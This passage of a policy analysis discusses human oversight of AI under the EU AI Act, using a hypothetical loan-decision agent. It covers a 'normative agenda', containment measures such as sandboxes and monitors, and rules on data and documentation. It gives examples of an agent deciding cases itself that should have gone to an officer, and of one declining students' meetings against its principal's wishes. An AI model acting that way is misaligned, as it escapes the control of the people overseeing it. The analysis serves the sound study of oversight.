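The underwriters could mark which of the 20,000 old applications needed a closer look, and the model could learn to refer similar ones to the lender's officers. If the underwriters disagree on 30% of self-employed applicants but only 8% of the others, the company should warn the lender that the model may be less reliable for self-employed applicants, and the lender could send more of them to its officers.

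Training can also improve the model's explanations. The simplest method is to have raters choose the clearer of two explanations, but that can reward a fluent account of a wrong decision. It would be more relevant to test whether officers find more planted errors when they read the explanations. The company could then reward the kinds of explanation that helped them.

An agent can learn to stop when an officer tells it to, or to hand over a case when an applicant's documents conflict, but learned behavior is not completely reliable. If 200 applications a month contain conflicting documents and the agent hands over 95% of them, it still decides ten by itself. A separate check that holds every refusal with conflicting documents could catch those ten if it detected the conflict.

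Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make an agent respect limits, which they regard as complementary. Alignment is their term for doing this through training. Internal containment uses parts of the agent's software that restrict its actions whatever it has learned. External containment uses measures such as sandboxes, monitors and procedures for handing control back to a person.

Even a model that defers, explains and stops perfectly doesn't oversee itself in the sense the Act requires. The lender must still assign competent people with the authority to intervene. The 60 underwriters can't be those people if their contracts ended before the lender switched the system on.

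### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues have made the most developed case for counting work done in advance as oversight. Approving every action an agent takes is impractical, and they point out in their September 2026 account of anticipatory oversight that reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened.

They propose that the person responsible for an agent write a "normative agenda" before the agent acts. The agenda has four parts, shown here with examples of what the lender might write for its loan agent.

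| Part of the agenda | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Decide each application within two days, but put accuracy before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | Do not search social media or contact an employer without permission |
| Considerations | Do not disadvantage people merely because their income is irregular |
| Escalation triggers | Hand the case to an officer if the documents conflict |

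The person then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In Baum and colleagues' example, a research leader's agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, however, most of those meetings are with students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about mentoring and would object to the pattern, but no single refusal would reveal it. After reading the log, the research leader can add a rule that protects time for students.

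The revision separates this from the underwriters' work, which Baum and Laux would class as design. Retraining can still be part of oversight. Suppose the lender's officers notice in March that the agent keeps asking self-employed applicants for the wrong documents. They write 200 corrected examples, the provider retrains the agent, and the officers check its behaviour in April. They have done the same kind of work as the underwriters, but in response to a live system that they continue to watch. The retraining helps April's applicants, but someone still needs to reopen the cases of those the agent wrongly refused in March.

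Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. They match three properties of a well-designed agent to the abilities that the article requires:

- People can inspect the agent's actions against the agenda, which helps them understand and monitor it.
- People can express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, instead of a flat list of rules, which helps them interpret what the agent does.
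- People can modify the agenda and have the agent follow the new version. Together with containment, this supports overriding and stopping the agent.

The three properties match the article's requirements well for monitoring but less well for overriding. A limit written in January can prevent a type of refusal, but it can't reverse a refusal that the agent sends in June for a reason nobody expected. Baum and colleagues accept this and say that anticipatory oversight must complement reactive oversight, in which people respond to what the system does. The escalation triggers specify when someone has to step in. Baum and colleagues don't match any of the three properties to the article's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, which could also affect a person who reads the agent's logs.

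### Who answers for the limits

Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer will normally write the agenda as part of its duty to organise oversight. The provider has to build an agent that can follow the agenda, and might also supply a default version. If the lender accepted the provider's default and never reviewed it, the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from ordinary design.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Baum and colleagues say it is an open question whether writing a detailed agenda could have this effect. If it did, the lender would take on the provider's much heavier duties because it tried to oversee the agent properly.

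The European Union's July 2026 amendments would soften that result. The original provider would have to give the lender enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The lender would still need staff who could use the documentation and run the tests. A lender with no engineers might prefer to write a vaguer agenda.

Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the agenda has a moral responsibility to explain any harm within the scope of their role, even if they did everything that anyone could reasonably expect. That person is not necessarily to blame, because the explanation may show that they did nothing wrong. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda because of how its provider built it, the provider owes an explanation too. The paper leaves open how this would translate into fault under the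 AI Act and who would have to pay compensation.

The account does not yet extend to the lender, because Baum and colleagues limit it to one person supervising one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover shared oversight or an institution acting as supervisor. At the lender, the head of lending might write the purposes, a lawyer the boundaries and an engineer the escalation triggers, and each could reasonably assume another was reading the logs.

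They also warn of an illusion of control. A lender could produce a well-written agenda, hold a monthly inspection meeting and keep minutes without changing what the agent does. One sign of this would be an agenda that stayed the same for a year while officers kept finding the same mistakes.

Evidence from deployed agents suggests that current systems don't have the three properties to the necessary degree. Baum and colleagues think that if effective oversight of high-risk agents depends on those properties, organisations should postpone using such agents until the systems have them. A provider therefore can't cite their paper to show that advance instructions are enough.

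### Rules about the training itself

Article 10 of the AI Act regulates the data that providers use to develop high-risk systems, and part of it directly covers work like the underwriters'. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose.

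The company should therefore keep the instructions it gave the underwriters, their individual judgements, and its reasons for settling disagreements by majority vote. Three underwriters judged every application, so the company can measure how often they disagreed. A company that collected only one label per item, as OpenAI did for most of its InstructGPT comparisons, would find it harder to estimate how many labels were wrong.

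The article also requires practices for formulating assumptions about what the data measure. The underwriters' labels record what experienced people would have decided, not whether the borrowers repaid. If the company called the labels "creditworthy" and "not creditworthy", it would hide the assumption that those decisions match repayment, when an applicant whom all three underwriters would have refused might have repaid every instalment.

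A carefully labelled data set can still be unsuitable for a particular lender. Suppose only 300 of the 20,000 applications (1.5%) came from self-employed people, but 12% of the lender's applicants are self-employed. A representative sample would include about 2,400. The model might perform badly for this group even if the underwriters judged all 300 applications correctly. Article 10 requires the provider to identify such gaps and work out how to address them.

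Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This happens at the lender, which retrains its model each month on decisions that officers make after seeing the model's score.

Checking for bias may require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin, that the company would otherwise avoid using. The July 2026 amendments put the rules for this in a new Article 4a. Providers may use such data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data and delete it when they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

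The provider's technical documentation must show that the system meets these requirements. VDE, a German engineering association, lists procedures for labelling and cleaning data among the things to document. The underwriters' records are direct evidence for this purpose, and better evidence than an officer's signature on a refusal.

Article 10 doesn't require a human to do the labelling, however. A provider could use a language model to label all 20,000 applications and comply if the data were good enough. Having the underwriters do it may be the best way to get good data, but the duty concerns the quality of the data. Like Article 14, Article 10 does not yet apply to the lender's system, and most of the technical standards that would help providers follow the high-risk rules are unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

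### Documenting alignment and fine-tuning

The lender's supplier may have built its system on a general-purpose model, such as another company's large language model. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act then regulates the model and the system separately, and their providers may have different duties. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

*Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every provider that must prepare this documentation for a general-purpose model to describe its training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For a model trained with RLHF, an accurate answer to the last point would include the reward model's score. The provider must also describe where its data came from, how it selected the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and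 bias.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe in detail, where applicable, how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning", and how they tested it by trying to make it misbehave. A model falls into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave its contractors different priorities for training and for the final evaluation. A regulator who read only that "human experts ranked the answers" would not learn this. Useful documentation would include the instructions, who the contractors were, how often they agreed and what the provider did when they disagreed.

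The annex requires providers to describe this work but does not require a particular amount of human judgement. A provider that relied entirely on AI feedback could comply by documenting that method accurately. The Commission has not yet asked for technical standards on general-purpose models and refers providers to a code of practice instead. The European Parliament notes that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

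Documentation of a general-purpose model also shows little about the lender's own system. Forty contractors may have taught the model to write clear and honest answers, but Article 10 would still require the supplier's data to suit loan applicants. The table shows how far the work of contractors or underwriters helps to meet each duty.

| Duty | What training work contributes | What is still missing |
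|---|---|---|
| A human decision before the result applies (GDPR Article 22 and its UK replacement, Platform Work Directive, California SB 1120) | A more accurate recommendation for the person who decides | Someone with the required authority who considers this person's case |
| Human review after an automated decision (GDPR Article 22(3), Colorado SB 26-189) | Fewer wrong decisions and clearer explanations of them | A person who considers the objection and can change the result |
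| A system that people can oversee (AI Act Article 14) | A model that hands over doubtful cases, explains its outputs and responds to a stop command | Controls outside the model, and evidence that overseers can use them |
| People to oversee the system (AI Act Article 26) | Examples of the model's mistakes for training staff | Competent staff with authority and support while the system runs |
| Suitable training data (AI Act Article 10) | Direct evidence, such as labelling instructions, individual labels and bias checks | Data that represent the people the system will assess, and plans to address any gaps |
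| Documentation of a general-purpose model (AI Act Annex XI) | The facts to document, such as raters' instructions and the methods used for alignment and fine-tuning | An accurate written account, plus details of the model's other data, design, computing and energy use |
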